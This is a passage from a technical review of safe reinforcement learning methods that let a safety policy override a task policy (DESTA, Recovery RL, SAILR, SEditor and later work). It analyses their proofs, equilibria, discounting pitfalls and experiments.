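The new guesses therefore differ by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$. Since $\gamma < 1$, all guesses converge to the same fixed point. The fork example reaches it in two rounds because the trip has two steps. For a robot that repeats its trip forever, the gap may shrink by only 1% a round at $\gamma = 0.99$, so halving it can take 69 rounds.

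Proposition 1 is the obstacle condition from impulse control. The safety policy should override wherever $(\mathcal{M}v^*)(s) = v^*(s)$, where $v^*$ is the fixed point. Mguni and colleagues write this as $\mathfrak{g}(s) = H(\mathcal{M}Q_2 - Q_2)$, where $H$ is a step function that is 0 for negative numbers and 1 for positive ones. Since the difference is never positive, the formula works only if $H(0) = 1$.

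Theorem 2 is about learning these values from experience, without a table of transition probabilities. After each step the learner moves its estimate a fraction $\alpha_t$ of the way towards a target:

$$Q_{t+1}(s_t,a_t) = (1-\alpha_t)\,Q_t(s_t,a_t) + \alpha_t \max\big\{\mathcal{M}Q_t(s_t,a_t),\ -L(s_t,a_t) + \gamma\,Q_t(s_{t+1})\big\}.$$

Here $Q_t(s_{t+1})$ is short for the current estimate of the next state's value. According to the theorem, $Q_t$ converges to the optimal $Q_2^*$ with probability 1.

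Theorem 3 replaces the table of values with a weighted sum of fixed features, $\Phi r$, where $r$ is the list of weights. It states that the weights converge to some $r^*$ with

$$\|\Phi r^* - Q^*\| \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}\ \|\Pi Q^* - Q^*\|,$$

where $\Pi Q^*$ is the closest that any weighted sum of the features can come to the true values. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor is about 7.1. If the best possible fit is off by 1 on average (as a root mean square), the learned values could be off by 7, which is more than the whole intervention cost in the bridge example. A lemma in the appendix bounds how much worse the agent does by acting on the learned values, and there the factor is about 1,400.

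### Errors in the proofs

Theorem 1 is correct, but the printed proof contains a false step. To show that $T$ is a contraction, the appendix compares the value of overriding under one guess with the value of letting the action through under another, and asserts that they differ by at most $\gamma$ times the distance between the guesses. If the two guesses are the same, that distance is 0, so overriding and not overriding would always have to be worth the same. In the bridge example they are worth −5 and −10. The proof doesn't need this step, because the inequality for maxima compares overriding with overriding and letting through with letting through. (The appendix also lets the no-override option use the best action for the safety player instead of the task policy's action. That is a different problem, but the same inequality covers it.)

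Theorem 2 has a more serious problem. The target is the larger of two numbers, one of which depends on the single next state that the learner observed. Suppose the hazard in the bridge example is a state that the robot may enter on the next step, and there is no discounting. After one crossing in ten, the learner compares −5 for an override with −100 and records −5. After the other nine, it compares −5 with 0 and records 0. The recorded values average −0.5, but the correct value is −5, the larger of −5 for an override and an average of −10 without one.

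In effect, the update computes the value of a safety policy that could wait to see whether the hazard occurs before deciding to override. The proof treats the average of the maxima as the maximum of the averages, and in general the two are equal only when the next state is certain. The error also changes the decision, because with estimates of −0.5 for the crossing and −5 for the override, the rule in Proposition 1 lets the robot cross, although overriding is the better choice at $c = 5$.

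The fix is to keep separate estimates for overriding and for letting the action through, average each over many steps, and only then take the maximum. If the task policy is fixed, this is ordinary Q-learning on an MDP. It converges under standard conditions, which include having finitely many states and actions and trying every action in every state infinitely often.

I can't be as kind to Theorem 3.

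The proof of Theorem 3 reuses the false step from the proof of Theorem 1. The inequality for maxima doesn't repair it, because that inequality bounds the largest error over all states, while Theorem 3 uses the average error over the states in the training data. An override can send the robot to states that are rare in those data, where a large error barely affects the average. The argument resembles a known one for optimal stopping, where an intervention ends the process and has a fixed value. In DESTA, the process continues after an intervention. The theorem may hold under extra conditions, but the printed proof doesn't establish it.

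It also assumes that the states come from a stationary process, but an intervention policy that is still learning changes which states the robot visits. Its statement refers to Algorithm 1, but that algorithm uses SAC to train neural networks, not a weighted sum of fixed features.

### Two learners at once

Theorem 1 maximises over safety policies for each task policy, so it identifies the safety policy's best response. A Nash equilibrium also requires the task policy to be a best response to the safety policy, which none of the theorems proves. Theorem 1 therefore establishes less than Mguni and colleagues claim when they introduce these results as a proof that DESTA converges to an optimal solution of the whole system. The theorems apply better to a fixed task policy, such as Dijkstra's algorithm, than to two policies in training.

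Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, makes the same distinction for games in general. Treating the other players as part of the environment is correct while their policies are frozen, but not while everyone is learning. In the intervention game, each change in the task policy changes the operator $T$, so the fixed point moves while the safety policy is still approaching it.

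In the bridge example, the two learners can fail to converge when $c = 5$ and the intervention policy depends only on the state, as in Algorithm 1.

1. The task policy always proposes the bridge, so the safety policy's best response is to override every time.
2. The task policy now receives 6 whatever it proposes. Nothing keeps its proposals at the bridge, and they may drift towards the detour.
3. Once it proposes the bridge on fewer than half of the trips, the expected harm is below 5 per trip, and the safety policy's best response is to stop intervening.
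4. The bridge now pays 10 and the detour 6, so the task policy returns to the bridge. Until the safety policy reacts, the hazard occurs on one trip in ten.

The safety policy plays a best response at steps 1 and 3, as Theorem 1 guarantees, and the cycle can still start again. There is an equilibrium in which the task policy always proposes the bridge and the safety policy always overrides it, since neither gains by changing alone. But the learners need not stay there, because the task policy does no worse if it changes.

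If the safety policy sees the proposal and overrides only the bridge, any mixture of the two proposals is a best response for the task policy, so there are many equilibria. The safety policy's cost in these equilibria can be anything from 0 to 5 per trip, and a designer who knows only that the players have reached an equilibrium can't tell which cost to expect.

Garrido-Merchán also covers impossibility results for "uncoupled" learning rules, in which each player adjusts its policy without using the other's payoffs. No such rule can guarantee convergence to a Nash equilibrium in every game. DESTA's learners are uncoupled because the task policy learns only from the reward and the safety policy only from safety and intervention costs. They might still converge in intervention games, which are a special class, but that would require a proof.

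### How hard it is to find an equilibrium

Even with a complete model of the environment, equilibria can be hard to compute. In a Markov perfect equilibrium, each player's policy depends only on the current state and is a best response from every state. *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2021) proves that finding even an approximate one is PPAD-complete in stochastic games, which is another name for Markov games. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but finding it can mean following a very long chain of links to its end. A fast general method for one PPAD-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class, including finding Nash equilibria of one-step games.

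If the safety policy sees the task policy's proposed action before deciding whether to take control, the players move in turn, so the game has perfect information. Finding an equilibrium is still hard in general. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2025) proves that for two-player games of this type, computing an exact equilibrium in policies that depend only on the state is in PPAD, and computing an approximate one is PPAD-hard.

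These results are about the hardest games in a broad class. In the intervention game, it helps that the task policy's proposed action has no effect when the safety policy overrides it. Suppose episodes have a fixed length and the model is known. At the last step, the task policy proposes the action with the highest reward, and the safety policy decides whether to override it. The task policy couldn't do better with another proposal, because its proposal is either overridden or already its best action. The two choices are therefore best responses to each other, and one can repeat the argument for each earlier step.

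This backward induction is fast when there are few states and actions, and it never needs random policies. With discounting, it also gives an approximate equilibrium for an endless game, because at $\gamma = 0.99$ everything after the first 1,000 steps carries less than 0.005% of the total weight. But the resulting policies depend on how many steps remain, while the hardness results apply to policies that ignore the number of steps left. DESTA's policies depend only on the state, and its learners don't have the model that backward induction requires.

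Learning an equilibrium is harder still. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) reviews earlier results showing that Nash Q-learning, which extends Q-learning to general-sum games, converges to an equilibrium only under restrictive assumptions, and that methods based on learned values cannot find state-only equilibria in arbitrary general-sum games. A later algorithm, V-learning, learns a weaker kind of equilibrium, called a coarse correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, the players may coordinate through a shared random signal, and no player gains by deciding in advance to ignore it. V-learning's policies also vary over time. A designer could use such a method for an intervention game, but it would be a different algorithm from DESTA.

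*Stochastic Games with Minimally Bounded Action Costs* (Mguni, 2024), a later paper by DESTA's lead author, proves a convergence result for a game with two strategic players. Both players choose when to act and incur at least a minimum cost each time. The game has a unique value, the equilibrium policies depend only on the state, and a variant of Q-learning converges to the value with probability 1. But the game is zero-sum, like the paper's example of two firms that advertise for the same customers. One value function therefore describes both players, and the proof can use an operator much like $T$. The game between a task policy and a safety policy has two value functions, and as the bridge example shows, its equilibria can differ in the safety policy's cost.

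### Harm that an optimal safety policy permits

Now suppose that all the learning has succeeded and the safety policy is optimal. It can still let a certain disaster happen. Take $\gamma = 0.99$, $c = 5$ and a hazard with a safety cost of 100. The robot is about to enter a one-way road with no exits, and the hazard lies 300 steps ahead. Overriding now costs 5. The discounted cost of the hazard is

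$$0.99^{300} \times 100 \approx 4.9,$$

so the optimal safety policy lets the robot go, although the harm is certain and this is the last chance to prevent it. The cutoff for a certain hazard is 299 steps. For the 10% hazard on the bridge it is only 69 steps, because the expected harm of 10 has by then shrunk to just under 5.

This differs from the tendency to postpone an override, because on the one-way road the safety policy cannot act later. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 moves the cutoff for the certain hazard to about 3,000 steps but does not remove it, and lowering $c$ has a similar effect. Goodall and Belardinelli's discounting addresses the cause because it ignores when a violation occurs.

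Mguni and colleagues equate the discounted total of unsafe steps with the probability of a violation, which hides this problem because the total can rank policies in the wrong order. A policy that is certain to have one violation, at step 300, scores 0.049, while a policy with a 10% chance of one violation at the start scores 0.1. A safety policy that minimises the total therefore selects the certain violation.

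The equation becomes correct if the episode ends at the first violation and we interpret $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues after each step. The total is then the probability that a violation occurs before the episode ends at random. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the average episode lasts 100 steps, so this interpretation suits a robot on short errands better than one that must run for a year.

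### The experiments

Mguni and colleagues compared DESTA, built on SAC, with six other methods: SAC, PPO, PPO's predecessor TRPO, Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO, and CPO. A Lagrangian version adds a penalty for safety costs and adjusts the penalty's weight during training according to whether the costs exceed a limit. The team set the intervention cost separately for each environment and used a discount factor of 0.99 throughout.

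| Environment | What counts as unsafe | $c$ | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest Safe Route | nodes in an unsafe zone, each with a 50% chance of a cost of 100 | 5 | 70,000 |
| Lunar Lander | moving beyond a set horizontal distance from the origin | 0.5 | 100,000 |
| Frozen Lake | dangerous squares, with a cost of 10 per visit | 0.1 | 600,000 |

Shortest Safe Route is a network of one-way paths to a shared goal. An agent gains 100 for reaching the goal and loses 5 for every step. The shortest path runs through the unsafe zone, and the best return without entering it is 70, which takes six steps. Over five training runs with different random seeds, DESTA learned the safe route and reached 70 faster than every baseline. The other methods went through the unsafe zone.

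Mguni and colleagues attribute the baselines' failure to the higher reward of the unsafe path, but the result also depends partly on how they scaled the safety cost before subtracting it from the reward. One unsafe node has an expected cost of 50, while all six steps of the safe route together cost 30, so subtracting the full safety cost would make the safe route the best one for SAC, PPO and TRPO too. The short route keeps the experiment far from the 299-step cutoff, even though the discount factor, the intervention cost and the hazard's cost are the same as in the one-way road example.

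Two tests in the same environment used task policies obtained outside DESTA. With Dijkstra's algorithm as the task policy, DESTA clearly beat the baselines, but it did almost as well with a task policy that it learned from scratch. The other test started with an unsafe policy, which SAC had learned from reward alone, and used it as the task policy in a round of DESTA training. The combination solved the task quickly and safely. These tests are good evidence that one can add a safety policy to an existing controller, at least in a small network of paths.

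In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft must land on a pad between two flags. The environment has no standard definition of a safety violation, so the researchers chose one. They evaluated each method on 32 episodes after every 1,000 training steps, again with five seeds. DESTA had the best overall score and the lowest evaluation costs. It also had the lowest cost per step throughout training, which matters because the aim is to limit violations while the agent learns.

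However, the landing pad is at the centre of the scene, so a craft that stays within the horizontal limit is also better placed to land. Since safe behaviour mostly helps earn reward in this task, the result shows little about what happens when the two conflict. Mguni and colleagues present the result as support for deterministic safety actions, but comparing whole algorithms doesn't isolate that feature. A direct test would compare DESTA with a version that differs only in having a stochastic safety policy.

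Frozen Lake does separate the two signals. When the agent reaches the goal, it receives the reward of 100 only 70% of the time. From the starting square, it can reach the goal for the same reward by going right or down, but going down leads into danger. A map of interventions over 1,000 training episodes shows DESTA pushing the agent right at the first step and intervening most in the upper left of the grid, near the start. DESTA solved the task faster than the other methods, with the lowest safety cost. The safety policy never learns from the reward, so noise in the reward can't affect it directly.

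All three environments are small. The paper's abstract also mentions Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot navigation tasks, but the paper describes experiments only in these three. None of the six baselines hands control to a backup policy, as shielding and learned recovery methods do, so DESTA's advantage could come from the game or simply from having a second policy that can take over.

The DESTA experiments also have no Lagrangian version of SAC, which typically needs far less experience than PPO or TRPO. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy* (Yu, Xu and Zhang, 2022) includes both Lagrangian SAC and Lagrangian PPO as baselines on 14 navigation and racing tasks. The SAC version, which had an enlarged policy network, averaged 0.67 on a score that combines task success with a penalty for exceeding the violation target, and the PPO version averaged 0.04. The size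 of this gap suggests that some of DESTA's lead over the PPO and TRPO baselines comes from SAC. Plain SAC is the fairest comparison in the DESTA experiments, but it could not adjust the weight on safety during training.

The intervention cost varies by a factor of 50 across the three environments, and Mguni and colleagues don't report how the results change when it is higher or lower. Somebody with a new task would have to find a suitable value by trial and error, and unsuitable values could cause extra violations during the search.

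Theorem 2 and Proposition 1 apply to a learner that intervenes by comparing estimated values, which was unstable in practice. The experiments instead used a version with a separately trained intervention policy, for which there is no convergence proof.

Independent tests of DESTA would help, but no later paper appears to have published results for it as a baseline. Yu and colleagues object that there is "hardly any communication or cooperation" between DESTA's two agents, but they didn't include DESTA in their comparison.

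## Other ways to divide control between two learned policies

The DESTA experiments did not settle whether a game between two learners does better than simpler ways of letting one policy correct another. Three other methods offer a comparison. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) switches to a recovery policy when the estimated risk of an action passes a fixed threshold. SAILR, from *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021), switches to a backup policy when an action is riskier than what the backup policy would do. SEditor (Yu and colleagues) edits the proposed action instead of replacing it.

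| | Recovery RL | SAILR | SEditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides to intervene | a fixed test | a fixed test | the safety policy, through the size of its edit |
| On what signal | estimated risk of a violation | how far that risk exceeds the backup policy's | estimated future safety cost and lost reward |
| What the task policy learns from | reward | reward, with a penalty for triggering an intervention | reward |
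| What the safety policy learns from | estimated risk | nothing, if the designer supplies it ready-made | safety cost and lost reward |
| What the designer needs beforehand | recorded data that include violations | the set of unsafe states, a backup policy and an estimate of its risk | nothing |

None of the three has DESTA's fixed intervention cost, and none trains a separate policy to decide when to take over.

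### Recovery RL: a fixed limit on risk

Recovery RL relies on a safety critic, which is a learned estimate of the future safety cost or failure probability after a given action in a given state. Let $C(s)$ be 1 if state $s$ violates a constraint and 0 otherwise. The critic estimates

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma_{\text{risk}}^{k}\, C(s_{t+k}) \,\Big|\, s_t, a_t\Big].$$

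An episode ends at its first violation, so at $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 1$ this would be exactly the probability of a violation. With $a_t$ for the task policy's proposal and $b_t$ for the recovery policy's, the switching rule is

$$u_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{if } Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) \le \varepsilon_{\text{risk}},\\ b_t & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The critic estimates the risk of the two policies acting together under this rule, because that is how the robot will behave. The recovery policy chooses actions to minimise the critic's estimate, either with a neural network that outputs an action directly or by planning with a learned model of the environment. The task policy learns only from reward.

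In the bridge example, the chance of a hazard is 0.1, so the robot is overridden at a threshold of 0.05 and allowed to cross at 0.2. The hazard's cost of 100 doesn't affect this decision, so a designer who cares about severity has to account for it when setting the threshold.

Limiting the total risk ahead can also prevent small risks from adding up. On the route with twenty bridges, each with a 4% chance of a hazard, DESTA's optimal safety policy let the robot cross them all, which gave a 56% chance of at least one hazard. Suppose Recovery RL has an exact critic, $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 1$ and a threshold of 0.05. At the last bridge the risk is 4%, so the robot may cross. At the bridge before it, crossing would bring the total to 7.8%, so the recovery policy takes over. The same happens at every earlier bridge, and the risk for the whole trip is 4%.

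But Thananjeyan and colleagues set $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ below 1, at values from 0.5 to 0.85, with thresholds from 0.05 to 0.35. In their Maze task, where $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ was 0.5 and the threshold 0.15, a violation that is certain to happen in three steps scores $0.5^3 = 0.125$ and doesn't trigger recovery. Depending on the task, recovery starts only when a certain violation is within two to eight steps. With the Maze settings, the robot would cross all twenty bridges. The researchers discounted this heavily because, when $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ was too high, the critic rated so much of the environment as dangerous that it became hard to tell safe states from unsafe ones.

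The critic also needs examples of failure before the task policy starts learning. For the simulated tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues recorded 8,000 to 20,000 steps, of which 363 to 3,466 were in violating states. They produced the violations by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle, or by adding noise to a controller as a gripper approached some blocks. This is easy in a simulator, but on a real robot it means deliberately causing some violations, under supervision, to reduce the number that happen later.

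Recovery RL was tested on six simulated tasks: three navigation tasks, a maze seen through images, and two tasks in which a gripper must lift one block without toppling the others. Each method was run with ten random seeds per task and scored by its number of successes plus one, divided by its number of violations plus one. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method. In a physical test, using an overhead camera, a surgical robot had to bring its tool within 2 mm of a target without touching obstacles. Recovery RL scored about 3 times as high as the next best method in this test, over three runs per method.

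These comparisons are better controlled than DESTA's. Every method used SAC for the task policy, and all the baselines that used a safety critic got the same one, trained on the same recorded data. So the lead over the Lagrangian baselines comes from how Recovery RL uses the critic. But the ratio exaggerates differences when violations are rare, since going from no violations to one halves the score. Recovery RL also completed fewer tasks than the next best method when the gripper had to avoid a moving arm.

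On the block-lifting task, the method's performance collapsed without the recorded data. Freezing the critic and the recovery policy after the first stage of training hurt performance much less, and the method still worked well with 1,000 recorded steps instead of 20,000. The task policy rarely succeeded unless the algorithm paired each outcome with the action the task policy had proposed, even when the recovery policy had executed a different one.

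Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked which policy was in control when violations happened. In the block-lifting task without the moving arm, the recovery policy was already active for at least 95% of violations. The critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy couldn't get the robot to safety or was activated too late. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was active for 0% of violations, so the critic had failed to detect the danger every time. A better recovery policy would therefore have helped only in the block-lifting task.

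### SAILR: comparing an action with a backup policy

An absolute limit on risk works badly when nothing is safe. Suppose the delivery robot is already skidding and every available action, braking included, carries a 30% chance of a crash. Recovery RL with a threshold of 0.05 keeps the recovery policy in control throughout, although it can't improve matters. Wagener and colleagues object to this kind of rule for that reason, and compare the proposal with what the backup policy would do:

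$$\bar{Q}(s,a) - \bar{Q}(s,\mu) > \eta.$$

Here $\mu$ is the backup policy, $\bar{Q}(s,a)$ is the estimated risk of taking action $a$ and then following $\mu$, and $\bar{Q}(s,\mu)$ is the estimated risk of following $\mu$ immediately. SAILR intervenes when $\bar{Q}(s,a) - \bar{Q}(s,\mu)$ exceeds the margin $\eta$. In the skid, this difference is 0, so the task policy stays in control. On the bridge, with the detour as backup, the difference is 0.1.

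Like SAILR's rule, DESTA's threshold rule compares an action with its replacement. If the penalty for each hazard is 100, an intervention cost of 5 corresponds to a margin of 0.05 for a single decision. SAILR's estimate assumes that the backup policy stays in control, whereas DESTA's allows for the task policy to regain control and for the safety policy to override it again later.

The bigger difference is the task policy's training data. Wagener and colleagues train the policy on a surrogate problem in which proposing an action that triggers an intervention ends the episode with a reward of −1. In the real environment, the backup policy then takes over and keeps the robot safe, but the task policy doesn't train on what happens after the takeover.

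This removes the indifference that let DESTA's two learners cycle in the bridge example. Under SAILR the task policy gets 6 for proposing the detour and −1 for proposing the bridge, so it learns to propose the detour. If the designer keeps the backup policy and the test fixed, the surrogate is an ordinary MDP with one learner, and there's no game left to converge. (The algorithm allows the designer to update the test during training, which would bring the moving target back.)

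Wagener and colleagues prove a safety bound for training. The rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the probability of failure counts later failures less. For any task policy at all, including a random one on the first day, that probability under SAILR's interventions is at most

$$\bar{Q}(d_0,\mu) + \frac{\min\{\sigma + \eta,\ 2\gamma\}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $d_0$ is the distribution of starting states and $\sigma$ allows for a risk estimate that is too optimistic. The first term is the estimated risk of following the backup policy from the start. The backup policy only has to be safe from there, not from every state the robot could get into.

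A second bound covers deployment without the intervener. If the trained task policy's return in the surrogate problem is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, its failure probability on its own is at most the bound above plus $\varepsilon$. Its reward also falls short of any comparison policy $\pi^*$ by at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P(\pi^*) + \varepsilon,$$

where $P(\pi^*)$ is the discounted probability that $\pi^*$ would trigger an intervention. A policy that always takes the detour never triggers one, so the trained policy has to do about as well as that. It may do much worse than a policy that crosses the bridge, which is what the designer asked for.

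Deploying without the intervener matters when the backup policy needs too much computation to run practically on the robot. In one experiment, the backup policy planned 16 steps ahead at every step, and each training run took 24 hours on a 64-core server.

The bounds are loose, though. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a margin of 0.08 adds 8 to a bound on a probability, which can't exceed 1. The term is this large because the margin applies at every step, so the risk it allows can accumulate. With a margin of 0.05, each of the twenty bridge crossings adds 4% to the risk and passes the test, but together they give the same 56% chance of a hazard as DESTA. Wagener and colleagues used a margin of 0 in some of their experiments and margins of 0.08 and 0.2 in others, where the theorem therefore guarantees nothing. The deployment bound is demanding too. The largest possible return at $\gamma = 0.99$ is 100,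 and keeping the extra failure probability below 0.05 requires a policy whose return is within 0.05 of the best policy's.

The task policy should also always have a way to avoid being overridden. Wagener and colleagues call a set of forbidden actions "partial" if every state where an intervention can happen also has an action that passes the test. Their rule has this property whenever $\eta \ge 0$ and the backup policy uses the same actions as the task policy, because the least risky action can't be riskier than the backup's. Without this property, the surrogate problem can reward unsafe behavior. For example, a road might give a reward of 1 at its entrance and lead to a place where every action fails the test. At $\gamma = 0.99$, entering is worth $1 - 0.99 = 0.01$, and staying out is worth 0. The best policy in the surrogate therefore enters the road, and it drives into the danger once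 the designer removes the intervener.

Something like this seems to have happened in experiments by Wagener and colleagues. In one task, a simulated two-legged runner, the half-cheetah, earned reward for speed and had to keep part of its body between two heights. They compared the 16-step planner with a simple test that predicted the height one step ahead. With the simple test, the runner violated no constraints during training, but the trained policy was consistently unsafe once the test was removed. The policy trained with the planner was consistently safe. They think the simple test probably left some states with no permitted action.

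In the other task, a point robot earned reward for moving fast along a circle but had to stay inside a strip narrower than the circle. On both tasks, SAILR had far fewer violations during training than CPO and two Lagrangian methods. On the half-cheetah, it had orders of magnitude fewer, and its performance after training was comparable to CPO's. The experiments used ten seeds for the point robot and eight for the half-cheetah.

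SAILR relied heavily on information that those methods lacked. Wagener and colleagues estimated risk with either a model of the robot or a network trained on ten million simulated starting points, spread evenly over all states and actions. When the point robot's model had half the true mass and the safety cost was either 0 or 1, violations accumulated during training and performance got worse. A graded cost that rose as the robot approached the boundary mostly fixed these problems.

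### SEditor: changing the action instead of replacing it

Both switching methods discard the whole proposal, even if only one part of it is dangerous. A robot that proposes full speed and a slight left turn may need only the speed corrected. In SEditor the safety policy sees the state and the proposal $\hat{a}$, and outputs an adjustment $\Delta a$. The executed action is

$$a = \min\big(\max(\hat{a} + 2\Delta a,\ -A),\ A\big),$$

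where every component of $\hat{a}$ and $\Delta a$ lies between $-A$ and $A$. If $A = 1$ and the proposed acceleration is 0.9, an adjustment of −0.3 reduces it to 0.3. The factor of 2 lets the safety policy reach any action from any proposal, so it can still take over completely.

The task policy maximises $Q(s,a)$, the expected future reward from the edited action. The safety policy maximises

$$-\max\big(0,\ Q(s,\hat{a}) - Q(s,a)\big) + \lambda\, Q_c(s,a),$$

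where $Q_c$ is minus the expected future safety cost. The first term is a hinge loss: it equals the reward that the edit gives up, or 0 if the edit gives up none. The weight $\lambda$ rises while violations exceed a target rate and falls otherwise, as in Lagrangian methods.

SEditor's safety policy therefore weighs harm against reward, which DESTA's never does. If steering decides the route in the bridge example, moving the robot to the detour loses 4 in reward and saves 10 in expected safety cost, so the edit is worth making if $\lambda$ is above 0.4. If the short route's reward were 1,000, $\lambda$ would have to exceed 99.4. It would eventually rise that far, because it keeps rising while there are too many hazards, but the robot would keep crossing until then. A target of one hazard per 2,000 trips allows the robot to cross on one trip in 200.

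Many earlier methods measured an edit by the squared distance between the two actions. Yu and colleagues use the example of a racing car to show why this can mislead. The car has just come back onto the track, and there is an obstacle ahead. The task policy steers left and the safety policy steers right, so the distance is large, but the hinge loss is 0 because the edit doesn't lower the estimated future reward. A moment later, a small steering correction near the edge of the track reduces the reward a lot, because the car may miss the next section.

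SEditor starts with no recorded data, no backup policy and no list of unsafe states. It therefore has to learn from violations as it goes, and Yu and colleagues promise only that the violation rate will approach its target in the long run. They set that target at one violation per 2,000 steps, a fiftieth of the usual rate for Safety Gym, and tested on 12 Safety Gym tasks and 2 racing tasks with nine seeds each. (They also gave the Safety Gym robots a better distance sensor, since a robot that can't see the shape of an obstacle can't be expected to avoid touching it.)

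Their score, safety-weighted utility, divides a method's task performance by that of unconstrained SAC, then reduces the result in proportion if the violation rate is above the target. SEditor averaged 1.10, against 0.67 for the best baseline, Lagrangian SAC with a doubled policy network. The doubling shows that SEditor's lead doesn't come just from having more parameters. A score above 1 means that SEditor did better at the task than SAC, even though SAC was free to ignore the constraints. Yu and colleagues suggest that on the racing task without obstacles, the penalty for leaving the track helped the car find its way round.

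SEditor leads partly because it learns faster. On the 12 Safety Gym tasks, it was about 50% ahead of Lagrangian SAC in the main experiment. After ten million steps, when both methods had stopped improving, its lead was 17% (1.04 against 0.89). Yu and colleagues expected the safety policy to learn quickly because avoiding an obstacle usually takes less foresight than reaching a distant goal. The short horizons that worked for Recovery RL fit that explanation.

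### Does the safety policy need to care about reward?

Yu and colleagues' complaint that DESTA's two agents hardly communicate or cooperate is only partly fair about communication, since in the intended design the safety policy sees the proposed action first. (Their account of Recovery RL has a slip as well. They say that it fixes the critic after the recorded data, when in fact it keeps updating it.)

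The argument about cooperation is stronger. If the bridge example had a second detour, just as safe as the first but with a reward of 2 instead of 6, DESTA's safety policy would have no reason to prefer the first, because its intervention cost is $c$ for either one. SEditor's safety policy would choose the first detour, because it loses 4 in reward there and 8 on the second. Recovery RL and SAILR have the same problem as DESTA, unless the backup policy's designer has already taken reward into account.

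Mguni and colleagues defend full separation because the safety policy then never trades safety for reward, even for a bridge with a reward of 1,000. Separation also protects the safety policy from errors in estimating reward. In SEditor, if the estimate of $Q$ is far too high for a dangerous action, correcting that action appears to lose a lot of reward, so the safety policy may not correct it enough. DESTA works with a finished controller, but Yu and colleagues say that a pretrained task policy in SEditor must keep learning because the edits change the effects of its actions.

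These positions are partly compatible. A designer could train DESTA's safety policy to minimise harm first and use reward only to choose between equally safe actions. It would then take the better detour and still avoid the bridge with a reward of 1,000. None of these papers tests this design.

The closest experimental comparison of editing with replacement is an ablation of SEditor. Yu and colleagues trained a variant in which the safety policy's output replaces the proposed action instead of being added to it. This variant's task performance was clearly worse than SEditor's on the Safety Gym tasks but about the same on the two racing tasks.

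The size of the edits probably explains the difference. In the Safety Gym task that Yu and colleagues examined, most edits were close to zero, while in racing with obstacles many were as large as the formula allowed. When most proposals are safe, a policy that adds a correction only has to output values near zero, which is easier than learning to copy the proposal, as an overwriting policy must. This advantage is small when most proposals need a large change.

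That settles a question about how to build an editor, but it doesn't show that editing beats switching, because the overwriting version has no switch. It produces a new action at every step, whereas Recovery RL, SAILR and DESTA leave a safe proposal unchanged and so don't need to copy it. The comparison also doesn't test the effect of cooperation, since both versions use the same hinge loss. To separate the effects of editing and cooperation, one would have to train four versions, with editing or switching and with or without the lost reward in the safety policy's objective, and keep everything else the same.

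For now, the choice between editing and switching depends mostly on the actions. Editing needs actions that can change by degrees, like steering or acceleration, and makes little sense for a choice between two buttons. Switching gives a clear record of which policy was in control at each step. If an editor makes a tiny change at almost every step, somebody has to decide how large a change counts as an intervention.

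### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Most recent switching methods build on Recovery RL and try to fix a particular weakness. One weakness is that the critic can give confident but wrong estimates for situations missing from its data, as it may have done on the surgical robot. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) trains a critic that estimates its own uncertainty along with the risk, and the recovery policy takes over if either is too high. The recovery policy learns beforehand from people steering a robot out of near-failures, and doesn't explore on the hardware. In two simulated tasks and a real one, plugging in a USB connector, SEVI had 13.4% to 57.1% fewer unsafe events than earlier recovery-based methods. Shithil and Liu offer no formal guarantee, but Goodall and Belardinelli give guarantees for a method of the Recovery RL type, mainly for problems with a finite number of states.

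A new action is uncertain because the agent has not tried it, and it will stay untried if the recovery policy always overrides uncertain actions. The uncertainty threshold for overriding therefore limits both the damage the task policy can do and what it can discover.

*SafeExplorer* (2026) also keeps the recovery switch but trains the task policy to imitate actions only from successful recoveries. Versions that instead weighted each recovery by how well it went helped slightly on one simulated robot, did harm on another and never came close to the same level of safety.

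*Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) describes a switching method despite its title, because it edits the driving policy rather than each action. A gate switches control to the edited policy based on estimates of safety and recoverability. In tests on 1,708 driving scenarios, the edited policy intervened more often where the original policy had been unsafe than where it had been safe. The gated policy repaired more of the unsafe cases than retraining the whole original network for safety, which repaired 45.5%.

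*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) edits the proposed action, making the smallest change permitted by a learned critic that predicts safety over a stretch of future steps. SEditor instead measures a change by how much reward it loses. As the racing example shows, the smallest change doesn't always lose the least reward.

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, take a position between switching and editing. Their method, AutoSafe, executes a blend,

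$$u = (1-w(s))\,a + w(s)\,b,$$

where $a$ is the task policy's action, $b$ is the action of a known safe policy and the weight $w(s)$ rises from 0 to 1 as danger increases. The blend also reduces random exploration near danger. At a weight of one half, the variance of the executed action falls to a quarter. AutoSafe needs a safe policy for every state in advance, a stronger requirement than SAILR's, and its inventors tried it on a physical cart-pole, a cart that balances a pole, as well as in simulation.

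Blending a risky action with a safe one works when the actions between them have intermediate risk. The formula for $w(s)$ relies on the approximation that the safety margin changes linearly from one action to the other. This approximation fails when the robot chooses between the bridge and the detour, because steering halfway between them takes it into the river. In that case the robot would need a hard override, which AutoSafe allows on top of the blend.

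## Shielding: overriding by rules computed in advance

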